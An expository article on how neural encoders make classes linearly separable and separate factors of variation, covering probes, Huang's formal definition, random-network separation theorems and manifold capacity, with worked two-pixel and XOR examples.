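# Data disentangling by neural encoders: definitions, measures and evidence

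## What an encoder does, and two meanings of "disentangled"

An encoder is a neural network, or part of one, that turns an input such as an image or a sentence into a list of numbers. This list is called the input's code, each number is a coordinate, and the codes lie in a space called the latent space. Image classifiers and language models both contain encoders, and how well they work depends a good deal on how their codes arrange the data.

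Researchers call a well-arranged code "disentangled" in two senses. In the first, classes that were mixed in the input, such as pictures of cats and dogs, become easy to separate in the code. In the second, each coordinate of the code tracks one property of the input, such as an object's size or position. Researchers often describe both kinds of code as "interpretable", which also has several meanings.

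### From pixels to a code

Images of two pixels are enough to show how an encoder works. Each image has a single spot, light or dark, on the left or right of a gray background. Pixel values give brightness relative to the gray, so a gray pixel is 0, a light one is +1 and a dark one is −1. The four possible images are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), with the spot on the left, and (0, 1) and (0, −1), with the spot on the right.

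Suppose the task is to tell left from right. The simplest classifier gives each pixel a weight, adds a constant, and checks the sign of the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c. The points with a score of zero form a flat boundary: a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. Classes are linearly separable when a hyperplane can separate each class from all the others. Chung and Abbott (2021), in *Neural population geometry*, trace the concept to the early days of neural networks and note that classes are harder to divide when the boundary between them has to curve.

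Left and right are not linearly separable in the pixels. The two left images are exact opposites, so the weighted parts of their scores cancel and the scores sum to 2c. The scores of the two right images also sum to 2c. To separate the two sides, 2c would have to be positive for one and negative for the other, which is impossible. This is the XOR ("exclusive or") problem, which *Comparing Classical and Quantum Variational Classifiers on the XOR Problem* (2026) presents as a minimal example of a linearly inseparable task and credits to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert.

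An encoder can get around the problem by bending the space. Its usual building block is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes a weighted sum s and outputs max(0, s). Each unit therefore has a hyperplane of its own: the output is zero on one side and grows with distance on the other. Bengio, Courville and Vincent (2012), in *Representation Learning*, describe the code of a single layer as the pattern of which units respond and how strongly. For the two-pixel images, four units are enough:

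h₁ = max(0, x₁), h₂ = max(0, −x₁), h₃ = max(0, x₂), h₄ = max(0, −x₂)

Each unit responds to exactly one of the four images. A second layer can then combine the units' outputs into a code of two coordinates, a = h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂ + h₃ − h₄. The coordinate a is +1 for a spot on the right and −1 for one on the left, so a flat boundary at a = 0 now separates the two positions. The coordinate b is +1 for light and −1 for dark.

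Here the encoder changed the format of the information but added none, since the pixels already determined where the spot was. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a lion, shown once as a photograph and once as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits hold more information, but only the photograph would let a person recognize the lion in time to escape.

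An autoencoder pairs the encoder with a decoder, a network trained to rebuild the input from the code. Bengio (2013), in *Deep Learning of Representations*, writes the reconstruction as r(x) = g(f(x)), where f is the encoder and g the decoder. Training reduces the squared error ‖r(x) − x‖² and needs no class labels. In the example, a decoder that sets the left pixel to b(1 − a)/2 and the right pixel to b(1 + a)/2 rebuilds all four images exactly. An autoencoder whose code is as wide as its input could simply learn to copy the input (Bengio, 2009, *Learning Deep Architectures for AI*). Designers therefore add a constraint: a narrower code, noise in the input, or a limit on how many coordinates are active at once.

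Nobody can check a large encoder by hand in this way, so researchers use linear probes. A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained on an encoder's codes while the encoder is kept fixed. Alain and Bengio, who introduced the method, trained probes at many points in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier. The probes' error on the thousand classes of the ImageNet photo collection fell from 99% at the raw pixels to 31% at the last block the paper lists, with a drop at almost every step.

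Some improvement of this kind occurs without training. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that a network with random weights cut probe error from 8% to 2%, mostly at the first ReLU. They also warn that a probe with too many input coordinates can memorize the training labels, which makes its score meaningless.

### Untangling classes

The imagery behind the class meaning comes from neuroscience. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) asked why recognizing a face is hard even though the eye receives enough information. They started with all the images that one face can produce as its pose, size, position and lighting vary. In the space of retinal responses, these images form a curved surface called the face's object manifold.

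They modeled two faces, Joe and Sam, in images of 120 × 120 pixels, so that each image was a point with 14,400 coordinates and the varying images of each face formed a surface. Even mild variation intertwined the two surfaces like two sheets of paper crumpled together. The sheets never cross, so the pixels still identify the face, but no hyperplane separates them. On this account, the visual system flattens the sheets in stages until a linear readout, which a single neuron can compute, can tell the faces apart.

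The supporting evidence came from about 200 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex of monkeys, the last stage of the pathway for object recognition. Linear classifiers could read an object's category from these neurons despite changes in position and size, and more powerful nonlinear classifiers did not do much better. The same linear classifiers failed on an equally large simulated population modeled on V1, an early visual area, though comparing recorded neurons with simulated ones weakens this evidence somewhat. The paper's picture of Joe and Sam flattened is even weaker evidence, because it comes from 500 simulated neurons whose responses DiCarlo and Cox specified directly. They say that nobody yet knew how to generate such responses from real images.

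Their simulations compared two populations of neurons. In one, pose had no effect on any neuron's response, and each face's manifold collapsed to a point. In the other, each neuron tolerated only limited changes, and the manifolds became flat and lined up with each other. Both populations separated Joe from Sam, but only the second still allowed pose to be read out. An encoder can therefore disentangle classes without discarding the other information in the image.

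### Separating factors

The other meaning comes from machine learning. In 2009, Bengio used the term "factors of variation" for aspects of the data that can vary separately, such as an object's position, its orientation and the lighting. He suggested, more as a hope than a finding, that each stage of a deep network was "maybe disentangling better" these factors. The idea is older. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) cites a line of work going back to Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1992 for the common definition, which is that distinct dimensions of the code correspond to distinct factors. The paper calls this definition intuitive but imprecise.

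Disentangling differs from invariance. An invariant code does not respond to factors that are irrelevant to the task, while a disentangled code keeps those factors and stores them separately from the rest. Bengio and colleagues argue that designers seldom know in advance which factors later tasks will need, so the safest course is to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little information as possible. DiCarlo and Cox similarly prefer flattened manifolds to collapsed ones.

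A year later Bengio gave a working definition. A code disentangles the factors if a simple transformation of it, for example a linear one, can predict them, and ideally that transformation uses only a few coordinates. Later authors have disagreed about how much weight to put on the "few coordinates" part:

- *Representation Learning Through Latent Canonicalizations* (2020) describes the strict reading, in which single units each represent one factor, but reports doubts about whether that alignment helps with later tasks, and settles for linear codes without it.
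- Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel (2024), in *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning*, ask for a linear map that recovers the factors along roughly perpendicular directions. Those directions need not be the coordinates.
- *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026), a study of models of molecules, calls a code "linearly disentangled" if a linear probe can still recover a molecule's geometry after a linear projection has removed its chemical composition.

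The vocabulary of the two traditions has partly merged, since the molecular definition uses a linear readout, the standard tool for studying classes, to define a property of factors. In *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, Kuoch, Chou and colleagues (2023) use "untangling" only for classes and "disentangling" only for factors. They used rendered objects that varied in size, position and rotation to compare ResNet-50 networks trained with and without labels. The networks trained with labels shrank the object manifolds further and made classes easier to split. The networks trained without labels kept larger manifolds that were better aligned with one another, which Kuoch and colleagues take as a sign of organization by factors. This evidence is indirect, because alignment does not show that any coordinate tracks size or rotation. Still, the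 comparison suggests that a training method can favor one kind of organization over the other.

### Neither kind implies the other

Factor disentangling, in the strict sense, gives each factor one or more coordinates of its own. Class disentangling makes the classes in the data easy to separate or, in the strict sense, linearly separable. The four two-pixel images show that an encoder can achieve either one without the other.

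| Image | Pixels | Code (a, b) | Code (a + b, a − b) | a × b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light spot, right | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | 1 |
| Dark spot, right | (0, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 2) | −1 |
| Light spot, left | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | (0, −2) | −1 |
| Dark spot, left | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) | (−2, 0) | 1 |

The code (a, b) disentangles the factors perfectly, with one coordinate for position and one for brightness. Suppose the class is now a × b, which groups "light, right" with "dark, left". The members of each class again sit at opposite corners, and their scores again sum to 2c in both classes, so no linear probe can classify all four images correctly. A quadratic probe can, because it can also multiply coordinates and so compute a × b directly. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, place linear probes at degree 1 of a hierarchy of polynomial probes, and found that degree-2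 probes clearly outperformed linear ones on one language-model task.

The code (a + b, a − b) fails in the opposite way. Its two coordinates add up to 2a, so a flat boundary separates left from right, but each coordinate mixes position with brightness. Apart from a change of scale, this code uses the same four points as the raw pixels. It assigns the images to those points differently, which is enough to make position linearly separable.

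A class of the form a × b turned up in a network trained on records of the board game Othello. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that linear probes for black versus white stones reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my" versus "your" stones reached 99%. A stone's color depends on both whose stone it is and which color is to move, so color is the product of two simpler factors. If the researchers had tried only the color probes, they might have concluded that the network did not represent the board linearly.

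Whether a × b is linearly separable also depends on the width of the code. In the four-unit layer h₁ to h₄, each image has its own coordinate, so any grouping of the images is linearly separable, including a × b. Real codes are wide, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites a 2024 observation by Marks that XOR combinations of features are commonly readable in trained models. Marks saw this as a risk for probes. Among light spots, for example, a and a × b are identical, so a probe trained only on light spots might learn a × b and then misjudge every dark one. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation*, reading out the XOR took much larger weights than reading out the plain feature. Common training penalties discourage large weights, so a probe would probably learn the plain feature.

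Whether the code (a + b, a − b) counts as disentangled depends on the definition. It fails the strict test of one factor per coordinate but passes the test of Vafidis and colleagues, because the directions that recover a and b are perpendicular. A linear probe cannot distinguish it from (a, b) because, as Lee and Kondor point out, the probe can undo any invertible linear change of coordinates and give every input the same score. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) proves a matching result for predictors fitted by maximum likelihood, but finds that the two kinds of code perform differently when the predictor has to be sparse, meaning that most of its weights are zero. Recovering a takes one weight in the code (a, b) and two in the mixed code.

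### Three claims behind "interpretable"

Calling a latent space interpretable may mean that classes form visible groups in it, that single coordinates have nameable meanings, or that a person can predict the effect of changing a coordinate. These claims need different evidence.

Researchers usually look for visible groups in a plot. Codes often have hundreds of coordinates, so researchers compress them to two with methods such as t-SNE and UMAP, which try to keep neighboring points together. *The geometry of cognition* (2026) cautions that these maps can distort the geometry and need validation. Even an undistorted view can mislead. DiCarlo and Cox drew five flat manifolds in a seven-dimensional space and showed several three-dimensional views of them. Some manifolds looked impossible to separate in one view but clearly separable in others. Distinct groups also provide little evidence of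 linear separability. Noisy versions of the four images would form four distinct clusters in the code (a, b), but a × b would still not be linearly separable.

A researcher names a coordinate by looking at which inputs make it high or low. Bengio cites an encoder for Amazon customer reviews in which some units responded to the type of product and others to whether the review was positive. The separation was never perfect, so the researchers had to measure how sensitive each unit was to each factor. Some coordinates have no convenient name. For example, a + b is 2 for a light spot on the right, −2 for a dark spot on the left and 0 otherwise.

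Predicting the effect of a change requires an intervention, which means altering the coordinate and observing the output. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists measuring a concept with a probe and modifying it by adding a vector to the code as separate hypotheses. Even in the two-pixel autoencoder, knowing that a measures position is not enough to predict the effect of changing it. If b = 1 and a moves from −1 to 0, halfway between left and right, a person who has named a "position" might expect a spot in the middle, but the decoder given earlier produces two faint spots. A different decoder, which also rebuilds all four images exactly, produces a blank gray image at the halfway point. It sets the left pixel to max(0, b − a − 1) − max(0, −b − a − 1) and the right pixel to max(0, a + b − 1) − max(0, a − b − 1).

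## Huang's definition: classes that a flat boundary can split

Changcun Huang (2022) observed in *On a Mechanism Framework of Autoencoders* that the literature often used the word "disentangle" without defining it rigorously. The paper proposed a formal definition of the strict version of class disentangling, in which a network disentangles a data set if the data set is linearly inseparable at the network's input and linearly separable at its output.

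An encoder's output is its code. The definition applies to a finite list of labeled inputs and gives a yes-or-no answer. One misplaced image in a million changes the answer to no, and two classes that a hyperplane barely separates get the same answer as two that are far apart. The answer also depends on the labels. For example, the code (a, b) of the two-pixel images meets the definition when the labels are left versus right, but not when they are given by a × b.

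### Separating classes without merging inputs

An encoder can meet this definition by collapsing each class to a single point, but then no decoder could rebuild the individual inputs. Huang therefore looks for encoders that are also bijective on the data set, which means that different inputs get different codes, so some decoder can rebuild every input in the set exactly.

The XOR problem shows the difference between the two requirements. In its usual form, the inputs are pairs of zeros and ones, and the class is 1 if exactly one of the two numbers is 1. Two ReLU units are enough to separate the classes:

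h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) each activate one unit, while (0, 0) and (1, 1) activate neither, so the line h₁ + h₂ = ½ separates the two classes. However, (0, 0) and (1, 1) get the same code. Adding a third unit, h₃ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), distinguishes them because it outputs 0 for (0, 0) and 2 for (1, 1).

| Input | Class | (h₁, h₂) | (h₁, h₂, h₃) | (h₁ + h₂, h₁ + h₃) |
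|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 1) | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 2) | (0, 2) |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 2) |
| (0, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The last column shows that a second layer can reduce the code back to two coordinates. The four codes remain distinct, and the first coordinate alone separates the classes.

An encoder can also be bijective without disentangling the classes. The single coordinate x₁ + 2x₂ maps the four inputs to 0, 1, 2 and 3, so no two inputs share a value. But class 1 has the values 1 and 2, so no single threshold can separate it from class 0, which has 0 and 3.

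Huang proves that one coordinate is enough to keep the points of any finite data set distinct. A weighted sum w·x gives two inputs the same value only if w is perpendicular to the difference between them. A finite data set has finitely many such differences, so with probability 1 a random w is perpendicular to none of them. An encoder can therefore be bijective whatever the width of its code, even without training. The result assumes exact arithmetic. In practice, two codes may be too close together for a decoder to tell them apart reliably.

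### Linear encoders cannot disentangle

Suppose that an encoder computes z = Wx + b, and that the hyperplane v·z + c = 0 separates one class from the rest in the code. Substituting for z gives

v·(Wx + b) + c = (Wᵀv)·x + (v·b + c),

which is a hyperplane score in the input space with the same sign for every data point. Any class that is linearly separable in the code was therefore already linearly separable in the input. Adding more linear layers does not help, because together they form another linear map.

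The same argument applies to principal component analysis (PCA), a standard compression method that keeps only the directions along which the data vary most. PCA can even merge two classes that differ only along a direction with little variation, because it discards that direction.

Huang points out that a ReLU network has the same limitation if every data point activates every unit. A ReLU changes the weighted sum only when it is negative, so the network is linear on such data. Disentangling depends on units that output zero for some points and not for others, as h₁ and h₂ do.

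### Building an encoder that disentangles

To prove that ReLU encoders can disentangle, Huang describes how to choose the weights. Most of the method comes from a longer preprint, *Theoretical Exploration of Solutions of Feedforward ReLU Networks* (Huang, 2022). The method repeatedly splits the data in two until each piece has its own units.

Take three groups of points in a plane, A, B and C. One line separates C from A and B, and another separates A from B.

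1. The first layer has two units that respond to A and B but output zero for C, and two that respond to C but output zero for A and B. All four use nearly the same line. A slight tilt between the two units of a pair lets their outputs record where in the group a point lies.
2. The second layer has two units for A and two for B. The line between A and B extends across the whole plane, so it may also run through C, and some of these units might respond to C. To prevent this, they take large negative weights from the first-layer units that respond to C. Those units output zero for A and B, so the negative weights change nothing there, but they push the sums for C below zero. Huang calls this the interference-avoiding principle.
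3. C needs no further cut, so two more second-layer units copy it forward. They take large negative weights from the units that respond to A and B.
4. The code now has six coordinates, two for each group. The sum of a group's two coordinates is positive for its own points and zero for all others. A threshold just above zero therefore gives the hyperplane that the definition requires.

This encoder is also bijective. Points in the same group stay distinct because their two coordinates record their positions, and points in different groups activate different units.

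The method requires each group of points to lie in a convex region that contains no points from other classes. If two classes interlock, Huang splits them into smaller groups, down to single points if necessary. The width of the code depends on the number of groups, so for badly tangled classes the network would amount to a lookup table.

In this example the layers grow from two inputs to four units and then six, but Huang defines an encoder as a network whose layers shrink. Huang resolves this with an "embedding condition", which requires the data to lie in a flat subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input. Images of 100 pixels that all lie in one plane would satisfy this condition. Any line in that plane extends to a hyperplane in the 100-dimensional space, so the same cuts remain possible. The first layer can have spare units, so the layer widths can be 100, 7 and 6. The layers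 now shrink from the number of pixels, but the code still uses six coordinates to describe points in a two-dimensional plane.

Real images meet this condition only roughly. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2025), in *Linearly Separable Features in Shallow Nonlinear Networks*, examined CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 3,072 pixel values each. In most of its ten classes, 60 to 120 directions accounted for 99% of the data's total size, measured by the Frobenius norm. These directions can differ between classes, so the ten classes together might need as many as 1,200. Huang's theorem requires the input dimension to be "large enough" but gives no general formula, so it is hard to tell whether CIFAR-10 qualifies.

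### How strong the theorems are

Huang gives a formula for the simplest case, in which each class has one point. With n classes, the code has n² + n coordinates, because keeping the points distinct takes n and each of the n points adds n more. For ten classes, the code has 110 coordinates and the input must have more than 110 dimensions.

This is a weak result. In a space that large, ten points are linearly separable however they are grouped, unless they all lie in a flat subspace of fewer than nine dimensions, such as a line. Outside that exception, the points are already separable at the input, so by Huang's definition there is nothing for the encoder to disentangle.

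Even then, two coordinates would be enough, far fewer than 110, because a straight line can cut off any one of ten points on a circle. An encoder with nine hidden ReLU units can produce such a code by projecting the inputs to ten distinct values on a line and then bending the line so that those values land on a circle. With more coordinates, a hyperplane can split the same points in more ways, which Thomas Cover's 1965 theorem quantifies.

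Huang's theorems also establish only that suitable weights exist. The constructions use every data point and label, and Huang does not show that training would find these weights or similar ones. Autoencoder training does not use labels, so experiments are needed to determine what it finds in practice. Huang concedes that the constructed solutions "may only be some special cases of the solution space" and calls for researchers to keep searching until they find the one that training reaches. A later preprint, *On the Principles of Deep Feedforward ReLU Networks* (Huang, 2026), addresses how to explain trained weights, but for networks that fit functions, not for encoders that disentangle classes.

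The theorems also don't cover new data, because the thresholds and negative weights are chosen for a particular finite list of points. A new picture of a cat might activate none of the cat units, or some cat units and some dog units.

Huang is the sole author of all three preprints, and the one on autoencoders relies on the earlier one for the recursive cuts, the use of spare units and the decoder that rebuilds the data. It offers explanations for other researchers' experiments but reports no experiments of its own. Readers can check the result about linear encoders independently, using the short argument above. Other researchers studying random networks have also confirmed that ReLU layers can make tangled classes linearly separable, even when the classes contain infinitely many points.

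### Random layers also separate classes

In *The Separation Capacity of Random Neural Networks*, Dirksen, Genzel and colleagues (2021) studied networks with random, untrained weights. They considered two classes inside a ball of radius 1, with every point of one class at least a distance δ from every point of the other. The classes could otherwise have any shape and contain infinitely many points. Dirksen and colleagues proved that two random ReLU layers, if wide enough, make the classes linearly separable with high probability. Unlike Huang's theorems, this guarantee extends to new data if the new points fall in the same two regions.

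The catch is the width. In their bound for finite sets, the width of the first layer grows at least as fast as 1/δ⁸, so halving the gap between the classes multiplies it by 256 or more. The second layer is usually the bigger problem:

- For a finite number of points, its width grows as a power of the number of points in one class, and the exponent rises as the gap shrinks.
- For classes that consist of solid balls of radius r in d dimensions, it grows exponentially with r²d.
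- For classes of arbitrary shape, it grows exponentially with d in the worst case. If the classes lie in a few low-dimensional subspaces, the dimension of those subspaces replaces d.

Ghosal, Mahankali and Sun (2022), in *Randomly Initialized One-Layer Neural Networks Make Data Linearly Separable*, showed that one random layer is enough to make two classes linearly separable. For finite sets, they order the points from the farthest from the origin to the nearest. Each point gets a unit that responds to it but outputs zero for every later point of the other class. They then set the weights of the separating hyperplane from the last point to the first, making each weight large enough to outweigh those already fixed. The units of earlier points cannot push a later point to the wrong side, because they output zero for later points of the other class.

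Each unit used in the proof has some chance of arising at random, so a wide enough random layer probably contains all of them. The separating hyperplane can give the remaining units zero weight. Huang uses a similar ordered list for the one-point classes.

With N points in d dimensions, all within a distance R of the origin, their bound on the width n is

n ≥ log(N/η) / p, where p = R / (8(d − 1)λ) × (δ² / 8R²)ᵈ.

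Here η is the accepted probability of failure, and λ, which must be at least R, is the range of the random constants that the units add to their sums. This bound can be loose. Suppose the task is again to separate left from right in the four two-pixel images, but each image gains extra pixels that are always gray, and η is 1%. The bound is then about 6,100 units for three-pixel images and about 450 million for ten-pixel images. Yet the gray pixels do not bring the classes closer together, and four well-chosen units can separate them at either size. For three pixels, the margin that the theorem guarantees between the codes and the hyperplane is less than three millionths, so a probe might need very large weights.

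Ghosal and colleagues also give a bound that depends on the Gaussian width, a measure of the spread of the data, rather than on the number of input dimensions, so the gray pixels would no longer matter. But the required layer width still grows exponentially with a quantity based on the Gaussian width, and that quantity includes an unspecified constant.

Xu and colleagues found that a much smaller width is enough when each of two classes fills an r-dimensional subspace and the subspaces meet only at the origin. Their units square the weighted sum instead of applying a ReLU, so a linear probe on their outputs can form a quadratic boundary in the input space. Such a boundary separates the classes because each point is closer to its own subspace than to the other one, and the difference between the two squared distances is a quadratic function of the input. The required width grows roughly as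 r³ rather than exponentially. In experiments, ReLU units needed similar widths.

*Two-Layer Random ReLU Networks Can Separate Disjoint Classes* (2026) extends the guarantees to some unbounded sets and gives lower bounds on width. Below a certain width, a random layer may map two points from opposite classes to the same code, and nothing computed from that code can separate them. The earlier bounds may still overstate the width needed.

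### Separability as evidence of learning

These results weaken the case for treating linear separability as a sign that an encoder has learned something. A high probe score may reflect the width of the layer and the shape of the data, as in Alain and Bengio's untrained digit network. Xu and colleagues also found that codes separable at random initialization stayed separable throughout training, so a trained encoder's separability may come from its starting weights.

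Dirksen and colleagues note that their theorem for finite sets applies to points with arbitrary labels. A wide random network followed by a linear classifier can memorize those labels. To show that training improved an encoder, researchers therefore need to compare it with an untrained network of the same design and test both on inputs not used to train the classifier.

A graded measure makes such comparisons easier than Huang's yes-or-no definition does. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Linear Separability of Neural Representations*, score how close a target class A is to being linearly separable from the other points B:

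s(A, B) = 1 − (1/|A|) × min |B ∩ H|

The minimum is over all half-spaces H that contain every point of A, where a half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane. The fraction is the smallest number of points of B in any such half-space, divided by the size of A, and the score is 1 minus this fraction. A score of 1 means the classes are fully separable. In the XOR problem, any half-plane that contains both (0, 0) and (1, 1) also contains at least one of the other two points, so the score is 1 − 1/2 = 0.5.

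The score is "directional" because swapping A and B can change it. Suppose A is a single point at the center of a square and B is the four corners. Any half-plane that contains the center also contains at least two corners, so s(A, B) = 1 − 2/1 = −1. Any half-plane that contains all four corners also contains the center, so s(B, A) = 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Wei and colleagues prove that a linear layer leaves the score unchanged if it keeps all inputs distinct, a graded counterpart of Huang's result on linear encoders. Any gain must come from the nonlinear step, and they give conditions that guarantee one. If every point of B that was already outside the half-space stays outside and the step moves k more out, the score rises by at least k/|A|. They also show how to build a layer that achieves this when the data have a suitable shape. For XOR, their construction needs three units, which up to scale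 are max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂). These raise the score from 0.5 to 1 and keep all four inputs distinct.

Wei and colleagues then applied the measure to a vision transformer, a type of image encoder, on the 100,000 training images of Tiny ImageNet. They tested whether each of the 200 classes was linearly separable from the other 199 in each of the encoder's 12 feed-forward blocks. Their search can prove that a class is separable but not that it is inseparable, so the counts are minimums. The table gives the average number of classes found separable after each block's nonlinear step.

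| Training so far | First block | Second block | Other ten blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 65 | 99 | 101–111 |
| 20 passes through the data | 177 | 177 | 177 |
| 200 passes through the data | 177 | 177 | 177 |

With random weights, every block after the first already reached more than half of the final count. Training clearly raised the count, most of all in the first block, but without the random-weight comparison, training would seem to account for all 177 classes. The count was the same after 20 passes as after 200, so it does not reflect anything the encoder learned in between. All the images came from the training set, so the experiment does not show whether the same hyperplanes would separate new images.

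## Manifold capacity: how few dimensions the separation needs

Manifold capacity measures how many dimensions a code can lose before its classes stop being linearly separable. It can therefore rank codes that separate every class, which a count of separable classes cannot do. For example, a linear probe may score 100% on two codes even though one needs 40 dimensions to keep ten classes apart and the other needs only 20.

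### Cover's counting theorem

The measure grew out of Thomas Cover's theorem of 1965, which counts the ways a hyperplane can split a set of points. There are 2ᴾ ways to label P points +1 or −1. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2017), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, give Cover's formula for the number of these labelings that a hyperplane through the origin can produce in N dimensions:

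C(P, N) = 2 × Σ (P − 1 choose k), summed over k = 0, …, N − 1

The formula holds for points in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. It follows from adding the points one at a time. Each separable labeling of P points remains separable with at least one label for the next point. Both labels are possible if a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point, because a slight tilt then puts the point on either side. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through the new point removes one dimension, so this happens for C(P, N − 1) labelings, which gives C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

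For the four two-pixel images, the constant in the classifier's score acts as a third coordinate, so N is 3. The formula gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labelings. The two missing labelings are left versus right and the same split with the labels swapped.

In N dimensions, a hyperplane can produce every labeling of N or fewer points and exactly half the labelings of 2N points. In wide codes, the fraction it can produce drops abruptly from nearly all to nearly none as points are added. In 512 dimensions, it can produce all but about 1 in 50,000 labelings of 900 points, half the labelings of 1,024 points, and about 1 in 10,000 labelings of 1,150 points. A perfect probe score on 900 training images in such a code is therefore weak evidence that the encoder organized them.

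Classes that do have structure also become easier to separate as codes gain dimensions. Zhang (2026), in *Stochastic Separability of Embedding Manifolds*, proves that samples from two classes become linearly separable with high probability as coordinates are added, if the class means differ and the total variance of each class stays bounded. The theorem also requires a condition on the direction of projection, because along a random direction the gap between two fixed means shrinks as fast as the spread around them.

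### From points to class manifolds

Cover's theorem treats each point separately, but a classifier has to give the same label to every image of a cat. A class manifold is the set of all codes of one class. In practice it is a finite cloud of points, and researchers often use its convex hull, which adds every weighted average of those points. The hull is no harder to separate than the cloud, because if all the codes lie on one side of a hyperplane, so do their averages.

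Capacity can be estimated by trial and error:

1. Project all the codes onto n randomly chosen dimensions.
2. Give each class a label, +1 or −1, which all its codes share.
3. Check whether a hyperplane separates the two groups of classes.

Repeating these steps gives a success rate for each n. The critical dimension, N_crit, is the smallest n at which the split succeeds at least half the time. Manifold capacity is P/N_crit, where P is now the number of classes.

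With ten classes and an N_crit of 40, the capacity is 10/40 = 0.25 classes per dimension. If training lowers N_crit to 20, the capacity doubles to 0.5, even if the code has 512 coordinates both before and after training.

For random labels, the limits of the scale follow from Cover's theorem. If each class shrinks to a single point, ten classes need about five dimensions, so the capacity is 2. At the other extreme, if each class has M codes with no more in common than random points, the capacity is 2/M (Cohen, Chung and colleagues, 2020, *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*). With 100 images per class, that is 0.02, so a capacity of 0.25 would indicate considerable structure.

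A class can contain infinitely many codes and still have a capacity well above zero. Suppose each class fills an unbounded flat surface of D dimensions. A hyperplane can keep the whole surface on one side only if its weight vector is perpendicular to all D directions. P classes therefore use up PD of the N dimensions, leaving N − PD in which to separate P points. By Cover's theorem, this separation is possible up to P = 2(N − PD), so the capacity P/N is 2/(1 + 2D). Chung and colleagues show that bounded classes of the same dimension have capacities between this value and 2.

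### An average over directions

A probe looks for the best boundary, whereas capacity depends on how well separation survives in typical directions. Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, illustrate the difference with two clouds of points in a plane, centered at (−μ, 0) and (μ, 0). Each cloud has a horizontal spread of σ₁ and a vertical spread of σ₂. The best boundary is always the vertical axis, and its accuracy depends only on μ/σ₁. A classifier that sees only the projection onto a line at angle θ has an accuracy of

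Φ( μ|cos θ| / √(σ₁² cos² θ + σ₂² sin² θ) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The table uses μ = 2 and σ₁ = 1.

| Shape of the clouds | Vertical spread σ₂ | Accuracy in the best direction | Accuracy at 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needles | 0.1 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| Circles | 1 | 97.7% | 92.1% |
| Pancakes | 10 | 97.7% | 57.9% |

In this example, N_crit rises as the clouds widen, while the accuracy of the best classifier stays the same. Chou and colleagues argue that the average matters because a readout has to learn its direction from limited data, and because one set of neurons may have to serve several readouts. But a trained readout's direction is not random. *Representational learning by optimization of neural manifolds in an olfactory memory network* points out that capacity does not measure how well an optimal decoder with access to every neuron would perform. A pancake-shaped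 code may work well for a network that has found the right direction.

Needles and pancakes differ only by a stretch, which a linear probe can undo. Stretching can change capacity, but rotation does not, because random projections have no preferred direction. The two-pixel codes (a, b) and (a + b, a − b) differ only by a rotation, a reflection and a change of scale, so they have the same capacity for any labels. Yet only the first gives position and brightness a coordinate each. Capacity measures class disentangling but does not show what any single coordinate means.

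### Which labels count

Measuring capacity requires class labels, and papers differ in how they split the classes into two groups. With ten classes, there are 1,024 ways to label each class +1 or −1, 45 pairs of classes, and ten ways to set one class against the rest. Chung et al. and Cohen et al. mainly use random labels. *Two Speeds of Learning* compares pairs of classes. Some studies of language models use a single true-or-false label.

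The choice of labels affects capacity. For single points, Chung and colleagues report that capacity grows roughly as 1/(f|log f|) when only a small fraction f of the labels are +1, as when one of many classes is separated from the rest. For extended classes, this increase appears only if f times the squared radius of the classes is much less than 1. The same code can therefore have a higher capacity for one-against-the-rest labels than for random ones, and values from different papers are comparable only if the labels follow the same rule.

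Labels can also be continuous. *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables* (2026) keeps the ratio P/N_crit but replaces classification with linear regression. This would suit factors such as size or position, though someone still has to supply their values.

### How radius, dimension and correlation set capacity

Chung and colleagues used a method from statistical physics to derive capacity from the geometry of the classes. The weight vector of the separating hyperplane with the widest margin is a weighted sum of at most one point from each class, which they call an anchor point. A class's anchor point moves as the labels and the positions of the other classes change, and the statistics of that movement define two quantities. The manifold radius R is the typical distance of the anchor points from the class center, relative to the length of the center vector. The manifold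 dimension D is the effective number of directions in which the anchor points spread. Codes deep inside a class have little influence on R or D because they seldom affect the boundary.

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, give a simple approximation:

capacity ≈ (1 + 1/R²) / D

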